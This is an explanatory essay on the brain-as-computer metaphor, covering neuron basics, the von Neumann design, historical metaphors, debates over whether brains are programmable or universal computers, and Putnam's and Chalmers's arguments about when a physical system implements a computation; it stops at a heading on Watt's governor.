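# The brain-as-computer metaphor: what neuroscience shows and what it means for building general intelligence

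## Brains, computers and the comparison between them

The brain-as-computer metaphor describes brains in words taken from computing, such as code, algorithm, storage and processing. Neuroscientists have talked this way since the 1940s, and most still do, but researchers have long disagreed about whether they should. Some think the brain is literally a computer, others find the comparison useful up to a point, and others blame it for a good deal of wasted work. They disagree partly because people often mean different machines by "computer", so it helps to start with what brains and computers consist of.

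### Neurons, synapses and cortex

A neuron is a cell that receives and sends signals. Branches called dendrites collect its input, and a long fibre, the axon, carries its output over distances ranging from a fraction of a millimetre to the length of a leg. The signal on the axon is a spike, a pulse of voltage that lasts about a thousandth of a second and stays roughly the same size along the whole fibre. A neuron either fires a spike or does not, but the timing of the spikes and the number per second vary.

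A synapse is the junction where an axon meets another neuron. A spike that arrives there usually releases a chemical, which makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The size of that effect, called synaptic strength, differs from synapse to synapse and changes with experience. Most neuroscientists think these changes are the main physical basis of learning. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, most of them with thousands of synapses.

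A brain region is a part of the brain that anatomists distinguish by its position, cell types and connections. Many of the regions discussed in this debate are in the cortex, the folded outer layer of a mammal's brain, which is a few millimetres thick. In humans, cortex at the back of the head receives signals that began in the eyes, and a strip near the top sends signals towards the muscles.

### The von Neumann architecture and the cloud

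Nearly all general-purpose computers follow a plan named after the mathematician John von Neumann. An article in Communications of the ACM treats his 1945 "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC" as the symbolic founding text of computer architecture, though early builders relied more on lectures and reports from the following year. One of those reports, *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, lists the main organs of such a machine: arithmetic, memory, control, and a connection with the human operator.

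The memory is a long row of numbered slots, each holding a number. Some of the numbers are data and some are coded instructions. Suppose a program has reached slot 100. The processor (arithmetic and control together) sends the number 100 to the memory and gets back the contents of that slot, a code that means "add the number in slot 7 to the running total". The control circuits decode this and request the contents of slot 7, which is 5. The arithmetic circuits add the 5 to the running total of 3, so the processor now holds 8. It then fetches the instruction in slot 101, which might be to send the total back to memory and store it in slot 9. Some instructions make the processor jump to a different slot if, say, the total is negative, which lets a program repeat steps and choose between them.

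The machine is programmable because its instructions are numbers in memory, so anyone can give it a new task by loading new numbers, without changing the wiring. But everything has to pass back and forth between memory and processor, one step after another. *Natural Nervous Systems and the Brain*, a set of lecture slides on neural networks, lists these traits under the heading "von Neumann bottleneck". Present-day chips reduce the bottleneck with several processors and small, fast memories close to each, but their basic design is recognisably the same.

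Cloud computing pools very many such machines, so a cloud is in practice a large collection of central processors, even though it looks like the opposite of one. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US government's standard account, describes a shared stock of resources that the provider assigns and reassigns as demand changes. Customers generally do not know which machine is doing their work or where it is. A job can go to any free machine, and if that machine breaks down, the system can send the job to another. This is an idealisation, because real data centres also contain specialised hardware. The machines can replace one another because each is programmable. A server that handled payroll this morning can load different instructions and render a film this afternoon.

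### Fountains, telegraphs and switchboards

People compared brains with machines long before electronic computers existed. In the 1630s René Descartes suggested that nerves work hydraulically, like the moving statues he had seen in Parisian parks (Cobb, *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, 2021). He made the pineal body, which has no twin on the other side of the brain, the central master valve of this system (Graham, *An Internet in Your Head*, 2021). Experimenters later cut nerves open and found none of the fluid his theory required.

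Clockwork was another favourite model of the period, and it brought with it the broader idea that living things run by fixed rules which experiments can uncover. The anatomist Nicolaus Steno argued that because the brain is a machine, researchers should dismantle it piece by piece and see what the parts do separately and together (quoted in Cowles, 2020, *Peak Brain*).

William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone had a commercial electric telegraph on the market by 1846, according to *The Telegraphic Body*, and Victorians soon used nerves and telegraph cables to describe each other. The inventor Alfred Smee wrote in 1850 that whatever we see or hear is telegraphed to the brain. In 1863, the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz noted that the same kind of wire can ring a bell or explode a mine, depending on the apparatus at the end. He argued that nerves, too, all carry one kind of signal, and that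 sights differ from sounds because the brain interprets the signals differently. His argument has held up well, since a spike in the optic nerve looks much like a spike in the auditory nerve.

In 1894, the neuroanatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal objected to comparing the brain to a telegraph network, because a network that cannot form new lines is hard to reconcile with an organ that improves with exercise. A telephone exchange seemed to fit better, since an operator can connect any caller to any other, and the philosopher Henri Bergson called the brain a kind of central exchange. But Cobb notes that a switchboard does not contain even a simple feedback loop.

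Sceptics cite this sequence as a reason to doubt the computer metaphor. *Evolved biocultural beings (who invented computers)* quotes the philosopher John Searle's list of discarded comparisons (hydraulic systems, a mill, supposedly even a catapult) and argues that there is no reason to think our own age has found the right one. *The Brain and the Computer* calls the analogy with the computer our best present hope of understanding the brain, but concedes on similar grounds that the hope may be false. The hydraulic model failed because the nerves contained no driving fluid, and the telegraph fell short because brains rewire themselves. This history justifies some caution, but it cannot settle the matter by itself, and the computer metaphor has to be tested separately. Some ideas also survived the failed comparisons, such as Helmholtz's common signal.

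### How computing became the working language

Two books did much to make computing terms standard in brain research, and the first was by von Neumann. Yale had invited him to lecture in 1956 on the computer and the brain, but he fell ill, never gave the lectures, and died in February 1957 with the manuscript unfinished. It was published in May 1958 as *The Computer and the Brain*. Computer designers had also borrowed from the brain from the start. In the book's preface, which MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures* reproduces, his widow Klara wrote that he and his colleagues had tried to imitate some known operations of the living brain when they designed their machine in Princeton.

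Von Neumann began with the spike, which is either present or absent and so can stand for a binary 1 or 0. This fit Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 treatment of neurons as logical elements. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) quotes his conclusion that the nervous system has "a prima facie digital character". The rest of his book complicates that first impression. Vacuum tubes and transistors already worked about 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than neurons, while neurons were 100 million to a billion times better on size and energy use. An efficient natural machine should therefore have many slow parts working at the same time, and an efficient artificial one should have fewer, faster parts working in sequence.

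Von Neumann also noticed that nerves are imprecise. They signal the intensity of a stimulus by their rate of firing, usually between 50 and 200 pulses a second, which conveys a number to two or three decimal places at best. The computers of his day needed ten or twelve, because small errors grow over a long chain of arithmetic. He inferred that the brain cannot be running long chains and must get its results in few steps. His example was the retina, which reorganises an image across only three successive synapses. He still thought the nervous system was probably mainly digital, with some analog processes (ones that use continuous quantities). The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland went further in their foreword to a later edition, which the same post quotes. They wrote that the brain is a massively parallel analog machine and was never a serial digital one.

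The other book was *Vision* (1982), by the British neuroscientist David Marr. In its opening chapter, *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr recalls that recording from single neurons had been very successful in the 1950s and 1960s. Horace Barlow, for instance, had found cells in the frog's retina that respond best to a small dark disc moving to and fro, and frogs shown such a disc jump and snap at it. In the 1970s, to Marr's disappointment, researchers stopped making discoveries of that importance. More seriously, he came to doubt how much the discoveries had explained. Other researchers had reported cells in the cortex that respond to the sight of a hand, but knowing that such cells exist did not enable anyone to program a hand-detector.

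Marr concluded that a kind of explanation was missing, and he illustrated it with three questions about a cash register. The first is what the machine does and why. It adds, because addition fits our rules about bills: the order of the goods should not affect the total, and buying nothing should cost nothing. The second is how it adds, which includes how it represents numbers (thirty-seven is 37 in decimal and 100101 in binary) and which algorithm it uses, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The third is what physical parts carry this out. A child with a pencil and a machine with transistors may follow the same algorithm. Marr used "computation" to mean the subject of the first question, which is the mapping from one kind of information to another and the reason that mapping suits the purpose.

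This notion of computation let neuroscientists ask what a patch of cortex computes without assuming that it resembles a desktop computer. Edelman (2012) credits Marr's book with both boosting the science of vision and correcting its course. When people objected that brains are parallel and computers serial, Marr replied that this is a difference between algorithms and "not fundamental at all". He attributed the brain's parallelism to its wiring. Biological wires are easy to add because they grow individually and in three dimensions, so a brain can have about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells. His reply defends his own notion of computation, but it doesn't support the claim that the brain is laid out like a von Neumann machine.

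### Two pictures of the brain, stated so that they can fail

"The brain is like a computer" is too vague to test. Two more specific pictures can be tested, once someone spells them out. The single-CPU picture (a CPU, or central processing unit, is a computer's main processor) amounts to four claims:

1. There is one place of decision. Everything that bears on a choice converges on one region, and the choice happens there. Finding several regions that each settle part of the choice would count against this.
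2. Operation is serial. The centre handles one step at a time, so two decisions cannot take shape side by side.
3. Memory is apart from processing. The brain stores what it has learned in one set of circuits and fetches it for use in another. If learning changes the very synapses that do the work, the claim is wrong.
4. There is a hierarchy of command. The centre issues orders and lower regions carry them out, without starting or overruling actions on their own account.

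The cloud picture amounts to three:

1. Units are interchangeable. Any neuron, or any small patch of tissue, could do the job of any other if it received the right input.
2. Location makes no difference. The same task can run in one place today and in another tomorrow, so a map of which region does what would not hold from one day to the next, let alone from one person to another.
3. Loss is graceful and in proportion to damage. Destroying a tenth of the tissue costs about a tenth of the performance, whichever tenth it is.

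Few neuroscientists hold either picture in pure form. The Churchlands reject serial operation outright, and Cobb says the comparison with cloud computing or the internet is relatively rare. He sees its appeal, since it allows for plasticity and distributed processing, but he points out that damage to particular brain areas can severely impair some functions, whereas the internet is designed to keep working when key parts are lost. Graham does want the internet as the new metaphor, but he bases the comparison on flexible and reliable communication, which doesn't require the parts to be interchangeable.

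The pure forms are still useful, because each claim implies a result that an experimenter can look for. Some of the claims can also be true while others are false. A brain might keep memory and processing together and still make decisions in one place. A brain could also fit neither picture, for example if it consisted of specialised parts that cannot replace each other and no part controlled the rest.

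### Three questions

Whether the brain is a computer, whether it computes, and whether describing it in computing terms helps research are separate questions, though writers often confuse them. Whether the brain is a computer depends on how "computer" is defined. If a computer must be programmable, the brain qualifies only if something in it works like a program's stored instructions. A brain that isn't programmable could still compute, just as an old mechanical cash register computes sums even though nobody can load a new program into it.

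To decide whether the brain computes, we need an account of what distinguishes computing from other physical processes. A falling stone obeys an equation, but few people would say that it calculates its speed. Showing that the brain has no central processor would refute the view that it works like a single-CPU computer, but it would not settle whether the brain computes.

Whether the vocabulary helps depends on what researchers have found, or missed, while using it. Nerves are not telegraph wires, but comparing them to the telegraph led Helmholtz to a sound idea. A literally true description could also be useless in the laboratory if it were so general that it fitted every possible brain. Cowles adds that a metaphor can prompt some experiments while leading researchers to overlook others, so the vocabulary may help more in some parts of neuroscience than in others.

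## Whether a brain fits a definition of "computer"

In 2022 Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who both work on brains as well as artificial intelligence, tried to end the argument over whether brains are computers. They thought that the two camps were using one word for two different things, and that each camp was right about its own. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that the meaning of a word is in most cases its use, they looked at how people use "computer" inside and outside computer science. Their argument runs roughly like this:

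1. Computer scientists use "computer" for any physical machinery that could in theory compute any computable function.
2. Brains are physical machinery, and they could in theory compute any computable function.
3. So in the computer scientists' sense brains are literally computers, and there is no metaphor.
4. Outside computer science, "computer" means a man-made device that passively turns input into output, one step at a time.
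5. Brains do many things at once and constantly act on the world that supplies their input. In this second sense they are not computers, and the comparison is a poor one.
6. People who argue about whether the brain is a computer are therefore arguing about a word.

Hardly anyone in the debate disputes the fifth step. Most of the difficulty is in the second, which depends on how "computable function" is defined and on what "in theory" allows.

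### Computable functions and the Church-Turing thesis

A function, in the mathematical sense, pairs each input with one output. Doubling pairs 3 with 6. A function is computable if some algorithm gives the right output for every input, and an algorithm is a finite recipe that someone can follow mechanically, such as long division. This loose definition was good enough until mathematicians began to suspect that some problems have no algorithm. In 1900 David Hilbert had asked for a procedure to tell whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. To prove that no such procedure exists, mathematicians first needed an exact definition of an algorithm.

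Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each offered a definition of computation in 1936. Turing based his on the work of human computers, people whose job was to do calculations. His imaginary machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Under one such rule, a machine in state 4 that reads a 1 might write a 0, move left and go to state 2. Church used a system of logic instead, but exactly the same functions are computable under both definitions. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could follow mechanically. Nobody can prove it as a theorem, because the idea of following a procedure mechanically is informal, but computer scientists generally accept it.

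Turing also showed that some functions are not computable. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. A few writers, including the physicist Roger Penrose, have argued that brains can solve problems that no algorithm can. Richards and Lillicrap reply that nobody has convincingly demonstrated this.

Turing also described a universal machine, which has one fixed table of rules but can do the work of any other Turing machine whose description is written on its tape. A laptop comes close to this, but it has finite memory instead of an endless tape. Richards and Lillicrap therefore say "in theory", setting aside limits of memory, time, energy and noise. They require the ability to compute *any* computable function because otherwise a thrown ball would count as a computer, since its path traces a curve. They also point out that researchers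 use the word "computer" literally for DNA computers and quantum computers, although neither works like a laptop.

### What networks of simple neurons can do

Richards and Lillicrap give three reasons for thinking that brains qualify as computers. One is physicalism, the view that the brain's operations are entirely physical. Nearly all neuroscientists accept it, but it supports only the "physical machinery" part of the definition, which also applies to things that aren't computers, such as bricks.

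The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who discovered the maps of the body on the surface of the cortex, held the most literal version of the claim, even though he rejected physicalism. He believed that the brain is a computer and that a separate mind programs it. The theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette uses this example in *Brains as Computers* (2022), a reply to Richards and Lillicrap. Anyone who rejects the separate mind has to find another programmer or explain how the brain can be a computer without one.

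A second reason comes from artificial neural networks. Mathematicians have proved that such networks can compute any computable function, and real neural circuits can presumably do at least as much. The oldest proof in this family is also the easiest to follow. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated a neuron as a unit that is either on (1) or off (0). In the version that textbooks now use, the unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs, A and B, each of weight 1, there are only four cases:

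| A | B | Total | Threshold 2 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | silent | silent |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | silent | fires |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | silent | fires |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | fires | fires |

With a threshold of 2, the unit computes AND, because it fires only when both inputs are on. With a threshold of 1, it computes OR. Kube-Dojo's *The Neural Abstraction*, a history of the idea, adds that McCulloch and Pitts got NOT from an inhibitory connection, which keeps a unit from firing.

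Larger networks combine these pieces. A network that computes "A or B, but not both" sends A and B to both an OR unit and an AND unit. The OR unit excites a third unit, which has a threshold of 1, and the AND unit inhibits it. If only one input is on, only the OR unit fires, and the third unit fires one step later. If both inputs are on, the AND unit fires too and blocks the third. McCulloch and Pitts proved that for any logical expression that meets certain conditions, "one can find a net" that behaves as the expression describes.

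But the network's designer has to change the threshold from 2 to 1, because nothing in the table does. McCulloch and Pitts showed that every suitable expression has some network that matches it, which is much weaker than showing that one network can handle every expression.

Brette makes the same point with a pile of electronic components. With enough of them, someone could build a circuit for any computable function, but nobody would call the pile a computer. It would become one only if it also had machinery that built the right circuit from a user's instructions. If "can in theory compute" includes anything someone could make the parts do by rearranging them, then the pile qualifies, and so does any large enough group of atoms. Brette's objection seems right, and it defeats the argument from McCulloch and Pitts.

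This objection does not defeat every argument from neural networks. In 1995 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a single fixed network of 886 units can act as a universal machine. It doesn't need rewiring to run a different program, because the program is part of its input. However, the network stores its tape in the digits of its units' activity, so longer calculations need more digits, and von Neumann estimated that a neuron's firing rate conveys only two or three digits. Even if we treat this as another practical limit, like a laptop's finite memory, a brain may not be wired in a way that makes it universal, although it has far more than 886 neurons. Richards and Lillicrap would have to show that it is, and general theorems about what networks can do don't show how a brain is wired.

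### Who programs the brain?

Brette defines a computer as a programmable thing, and a program as a set of explicit instructions that determine in advance what the system will do. This definition allows for parallel, analog and quantum computers. He says that showing the brain is a computer requires identifying programs in the brain and a way of changing them arbitrarily.

The usual candidate for the brain's program is its synaptic strengths. In an excerpt from his book *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), Brette objects that this confuses parameters with variables. When a researcher runs the small network described above, the units switch on and off by rule, so their activity is a variable. The weights and thresholds stay fixed until the researcher changes them, so they are parameters. The researcher decides which quantities go in which group. In a living brain, synaptic strengths keep changing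 as part of the brain's own activity, and no outside user sets them. *Brains as Computers* also discusses Anthony Bell's 1999 argument that engineers design a computer's hardware so that it does not interfere with the software, whereas everything in a brain is "soft", including the cells that would have to serve as hardware.

McCulloch and Pitts's work gives Brette some unexpected support. Kube-Dojo quotes their theorem that "Alterable synapses can be replaced by circles", where a circle is a feedback loop. A network with changeable connections therefore has an equivalent with fixed connections and extra loops, so the line between parameters and variables depends partly on how the modeller describes the network.

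The theorem also creates a problem for Brette, because it means a network can hold its settings in its own activity, where other neurons can change them. For example, the unit from the table could keep its threshold of 2 and gain a third input, S, also with weight 1. The unit then computes AND while S is off, because it needs both A and B to fire, and OR while S is on, because either one is enough. A neuron that excites itself can keep S on. Another neuron can therefore change the unit's function, as the researcher did by changing the threshold, so no outside user is needed. Switching between two functions is far simpler than following arbitrary instructions, but ordinary processors get their flexibility from large numbers of such switches. Brette is right that the 1943 theorem does not make brains programmable. Only experiments could show whether brains contain enough switches of this kind,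 suitably arranged.

Some people say that evolution is the brain's programmer. Brette disagrees for two reasons. First, the genome specifies proteins and constrains how the brain develops, but it contains no list of synaptic strengths and, in his view, not even a rough map of brain areas. Second, programming means writing instructions with a goal in mind, while natural selection only preserves some random changes and eliminates others. He argues that calling this programming is a return to intelligent design.

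That is a good reason not to take "programmed by evolution" literally. But something can be a program even if nobody wrote it. Engineers sometimes produce software by random variation and selection, and it runs on a computer just as well as software written by a person. So someone could agree that evolution wrote nothing and still maintain that the brain has a program. They would then have to identify that program, and Bell's argument makes that hard.

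Others say that the brain programs itself when it learns. Brette replies that learning changes synapses according to particular rules, so it cannot produce arbitrary results, and that a cat, for example, cannot program itself to play chess. An experimenter with extremely good tools might rewire a cat's brain for chess, but then the experimenter would be doing the programming.

Rewiring can count as programming, as it did with ENIAC, an American computer from the 1940s. ENIAC first ran in stored-program mode in 1948, according to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*. Before that, its operators set up a new problem by moving cables and turning switches. But ENIAC's builders had put in the sockets and switches for this purpose, and a cat's brain has nothing like them.

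The cat is also a problem for Richards and Lillicrap. Its neurons work much like human ones, so an argument based only on the power of neural circuits would make the cat a universal computer too. Calling it one in theory doesn't solve the problem if that means only that the cat could play chess after enough rewiring, because the pile of transistors could too.

### People who follow written instructions

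The last and strongest reason is that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program that a digital computer can, given enough time. Suppose a clerk receives a sheet of instructions: if the number is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add one; stop at 1 and report the number of steps. Starting from 6, she writes 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and reports 8. The sheet works as a program, because with a different sheet she would compute a different function without anyone adjusting her synapses directly.

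In 2022 Brette wrote that an educated person can execute a series of instructions, so certain persons "might literally and trivially be computers", though brains, cats and young children are not. He considered this trivial because engineers modelled computers on people doing calculations. But in the 2026 book he says that neither a brain nor a person can literally be a computer, because neither is programmable.

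The earlier view is easier to defend. The book defines a system as programmable if a user can give it instructions that make it behave in a certain way, and the clerk meets that condition. Brette also seems to allow for this in a podcast interview from the same spring, Brain Inspired's *BI 235 Romain Brette* (2026). He says that a system could hold a pen and carry out computations on paper without having any symbols in its brain. If so, the clerk can follow a program even if her neurons do nothing that resembles running one.

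The clerk can still count as programmable even though she may get bored, misread a line or refuse to go on, so that the sheet doesn't fully determine what she does. Laptops crash too, and people still call them programmable. A more serious limitation is that instructions work only if the person can already perform each step. In the interview, Brette gives the example of cycling. "Push with the left foot, push with the right foot, repeat" looks like a program, but a child who has never learned to balance will follow it and fall off. The steps in calculation are reading, comparing and writing symbols, which are enough for every computable function but not for riding a bicycle.

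If the clerk memorizes the sheet, the instructions change her brain, and she can apply them the next day without the paper. This is probably the closest a brain comes to having a program installed. Language makes it possible, and the instructions can be almost anything she can understand and remember. The chess example also looks different for humans, since many people can read the rules and play a legal game the same afternoon, though playing well takes a lot of practice.

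A person who learns a written procedure counts as programmable for tasks made up of steps she has already mastered. This gives Richards and Lillicrap a real case, but a narrower one than they wanted, because it covers only people who can follow rules and relies on pen and paper to serve as Turing's tape. They say that a person without paper differs only in having less memory, time and energy, and that laptops have limits too. That is fair for humans, but it doesn't apply to the brains of mice, flies or infants, which much of neuroscience studies. It also doesn't show that a human brain works like a computer when a person balances on a bicycle.

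### Is the dispute only about words?

Richards and Lillicrap are right that people often argue past each other. When critics object that brains are not serial, they are talking about the von Neumann architecture, and Richards and Lillicrap agree with them. But even if Richards and Lillicrap and Brette all adopted the computer scientists' definition, they would still disagree about how much rewiring "in theory" allows and about whether a cat meets the definition, which is partly an empirical question about brains.

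Maley uses another definition, under which a computer is a mechanism that manipulates representations by way of the physical properties that do the representing. He thinks brains meet this definition and so are literally computers, though probably analog ones. He rejects Brette's requirement that a computer be programmable and Richards and Lillicrap's requirement that it be universal, because human computers used slide rules, which represent numbers by lengths and are neither programmable nor universal. He also argues that we cannot use computability theory to decide which physical objects are computers, just as we cannot use number theory to decide whether the number of clouds in a photograph is prime until someone has decided what counts as one cloud.

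The psychologist Gary Marcus uses the word "computer" even more loosely. In his New York Times article *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, he writes that if the heart is a biological pump, the brain is a biological computer, meaning a machine that processes information in lawful, systematic ways. For Maley and Marcus, being a computer is much the same as computing, while for Brette and under the universality definition the two are separate.

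Because "computer" has so many senses, common usage is an unreliable guide. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, refused to settle whether machines can think by examining how people normally use the words, writing that it would be absurd to answer the question with an opinion poll. Usage also varies between languages. The neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin, in *Metaphors We Live By* (2022), recounts how IBM's French marketing team looked for a name in 1955 that would distinguish its new machine from calculators, and chose *ordinateur*, which suggests something that puts things in order. Gomez-Marin objects to ending the conversation with "it is just semantics". Brette tells Brain Inspired that scientists may define words as they please if they then stick to the definition, but he thinks that in neuroscience they almost never do.

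Richards and Lillicrap have a practical reason for keeping the computer scientists' sense of "computer". They say it lets neuroscientists apply the theory of computation to brains, and they credit it with ideas such as content-addressable memory, in which part of a memory is enough to retrieve the rest. But these benefits don't seem to depend much on universality. A machine that could compute every computable function might be computing any of them, so calling a brain a computer in this sense doesn't help explain how it locates a sound. Content-addressable memory is a property of particular kinds of network, which need not be universal to have it.

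Reviewers have mostly sided with Brette on the literal claim. The philosopher Tim Crane wrote in the Times Literary Supplement that *The Brain, In Theory* (2026) argues forcefully that there is no reason to think the brain is literally a computer. Wang Xie reports Crane's review in *大脑是不是一台计算机* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and adds that the book's case is mainly theoretical, without much experiment or engineering behind it. Princeton University Press's page for the book quotes Gomez-Marin's review in Nature, which praised it for challenging "ossified theoretical frameworks". His approval is less surprising than Crane's because he was already a critic of the metaphor.

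Brette notes that most of the discussion has moved from whether the brain is a computer to whether it computes. Even Marr thought it misleading to call the brain a computer without qualification, and preferred to call it an information-processing device. Whether the brain computes is still an open question. In December 2026 two neuroscientists and a philosopher, Luiz Pessoa, Xaq Pitkow and Luis Favela, debated it on The Transmitter's podcast, in *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026).

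## When a physical system computes and when it only obeys laws

Astronomers can compute where Mars will be next spring, but the planet moves there under gravity without computing anything. Anyone who thinks that the brain computes has to explain how it differs from Mars. This is hard because most definitions of computation include too many things or too few.

### Simulating a process and running an algorithm

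In *Brains as Computers*, Brette uses the planets to distinguish models from algorithms. Newton's laws model the motion of the planets by describing how some quantities change. But that motion is not an algorithm, because it does not break down into elementary operations.

He makes the same point about neurons. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electric currents that flow through a nerve cell's membrane. Given the state of the membrane at one instant, the equations give the rate at which its voltage is changing. To simulate a spike, a computer uses that rate to update the voltage in steps. Suppose the voltage is −65 millivolts and is rising by 10 millivolts per millisecond. With a time step of a tenth of a millisecond, the program adds 1 millivolt, gets −64 millivolts, calculates the new rate and repeats. Most programs use a more accurate method, such as Runge-Kutta,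 but they still go step by step. The real membrane takes no steps, so halving the time step doubles the number of steps in the program but doesn't change the neuron.

Most biophysical models of the brain are dynamical systems, sets of quantities whose present values determine how they change next. Brette points out that a dynamical system is not necessarily an algorithm. Networks of McCulloch-Pitts units and deep learning models are algorithmic, but that doesn't show that the brain is. Anyone who claims that the brain itself runs an algorithm has to identify the algorithm's elementary operations in the brain.

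The Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe a neuron as a continuous physical system, but they don't rule out an algorithm at some coarser level of the brain. A laptop is also a continuous physical system, and an engineer can describe its transistors with differential equations. It runs algorithms because its designers made the circuits settle at a high or a low voltage and respond only to that difference. Brette allows for such an algorithm in the brain in a blog post, *What is computational neuroscience?*, where he compares a row of dominoes with a tent. Pushing the first domino starts a sequence of separate events, while pushing a tent shifts the whole thing at once. He thinks brains are more like the tent unless someone manages to map their activity onto discrete steps.

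The post also describes a sealed box of gas with a heater and a pressure gauge. By the gas law P = nRT/V, the pressure is proportional to the temperature as long as the amount of gas and the volume stay fixed. With the right amount of gas, the gauge will read 100 kilopascals at 300 kelvin and 110 at 330, so the reading is the temperature divided by three. The box produces this computable function without an algorithm, so knowing which function a brain produces tells us little about how the brain produces it.

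People say, for instance, that the brain computes where a sound comes from. Brette objects that "computes" adds nothing if they mean only that we can tell where sounds come from. If they mean that the brain goes through a series of small operations, they need evidence for those operations. If they mean that some neural activity represents the location, they have to say what makes that activity a representation.

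Some philosophers and physicists accept that the gas box computes, because they think everything does. In *Pancomputationalism*, Müller (2014) considers what one of them might mean by saying that a bouncing ball is all computation. The claim could be that it is useful to describe the ball this way, that a computation from its present state can explain its future states, or that bouncing is nothing but computing. Müller argues that the last reading has an absurd consequence. If a physical process were nothing more than a computation, repeating the computation would repeat the process, so a weather model would produce a real hurricane, just as a simulated calculator really adds.

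### Can a rock run a program?

The most permissive definition is the simple mapping account, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam put forward in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* says roughly that, on this account, a physical system performs a computation if we can match its states with the computation's states so that changes in one mirror changes in the other. In 1988 Putnam himself argued that almost anything meets this definition.

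His proof concerns finite-state automata, abstract machines with a fixed number of states and a rule for which state follows which. One of the simplest has two states and alternates between them, so that A leads to B and B leads to A. Now take a rock that warms up in the morning sun:

| Time | Temperature of the rock | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 15 °C | A |
| 9:10 | 16 °C | B |
| 9:20 | 17 °C | A |
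| 9:30 | 18 °C | B |

If "state A" means 15 or 17 degrees and "state B" means 16 or 18, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, just as the machine would. With other labels, the same rock runs a three-state machine that goes A, B, C, A. The rock doesn't have to warm up, because Putnam used an object's complete physical state instead of its temperature. He argued that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same complete state twice, because radiation from outside keeps disturbing it. No state needs two labels, so the labeling works for a run of any length and for every automaton that takes no input.

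John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990 with a less technical argument. He argued that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. He took this to show that computation depends on how an observer describes an object and is not part of the object's physics. If Putnam and Searle are right, "the brain computes" is true but uninformative. Neuroscientists could never discover which algorithm a brain uses, because every algorithm would fit.

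The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that the labels can be assigned only after someone has worked out what the machine does. That person then divides up the rock's history to match, so the rock contributes nothing to the answer.

David Chalmers argued in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the fault lies in the word "leads". Saying that A leads to B means that the machine would go to B whenever it was in A, however it got there. The rock doesn't meet this condition. If a cloud had kept it at 16 degrees for another ten minutes, it would have gone from B to B, which the machine never does. The machine's rule may also cover states that did not come up that morning, such as C, which leads to D. Putnam's labels don't match those states to anything in the rock.

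The gap between matching one run of a machine and implementing it is wider for machines with inputs. A turnstile is locked or unlocked, a coin unlocks it, and a push through it locks it again. An object could happen to match everything a turnstile did on Tuesday afternoon. But the turnstile would have stayed locked if the third visitor had not paid, and the object might not have matched that. Chalmers requires a mapping that holds for all possible inputs, including those that never occurred.

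This reply defeats Putnam's original proof, but Chalmers shows how to repair it. His version adds a clock and a dial to the rock. The clock is any part that reliably passes through a sequence of states regardless of its surroundings, and the dial is any part that stays where someone sets it. We can then label the successive clock readings A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and C, D and so on when it is at 2. Every claim about what the automaton would do from a given state is now true of the rock, even for states that never occurred. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since they can only follow a fixed sequence of states.

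When a computation takes inputs, it is harder, but still possible, for an object to implement it through labelling alone. For example, one device might answer 0 to every number, while another checks whether the number is prime and then answers 0. If the first device also has a dial and a record of every input it has received, the same kind of labelling makes it implement the second. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive, so he requires that the states have parts, that each part occupy its own region of the physical system, and that the parts affect one another as the computation specifies. To implement a three-part machine through labelling alone, an object would then have to store a copy of all three parts in each part at every step. It would triple in size each time, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger than at the start.

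No real object grows like that, so for practical purposes the trick no longer works. Chalmers still thinks that the imaginary giant objects should not count, but he leaves open which further condition would exclude them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one candidate, proposed by Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini in 2024. They require that we can learn exactly as much about the course of the computation from a physical state as from the abstract state it stands for. If the rock is at 17 degrees, we can tell that it is in A for the second time, but we can't tell this about the machine just from its being in A. The rock therefore fails the condition, and the clock and dial seem to fail for the same reason.

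In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which every open system goes through the same sequence of states, over a limited period, as a given automaton running its program. Chalmers can accept that, since he grants that the rock matches one run. They disagree about whether it matters what the system would have done with different inputs. This is a puzzle for consciousness, because it seems strange that disabling an idle part of the brain could change what someone experiences. It is less of a puzzle for computation, because a device that shows 4 for 2 + 2 but would also have shown 4 for 2 + 3 is not adding.

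Chalmers's definition also implies that everything computes something, if only by implementing a trivial machine with one state, and some people dislike this. Defenders answer that a computational explanation is informative because it names a particular computation. This leaves no difference in kind between a brain and a rock, but it may be enough for a working neuroscientist, because a claim that certain neurons compare the arrival times of a sound at the two ears can be false.

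### Watt's governor

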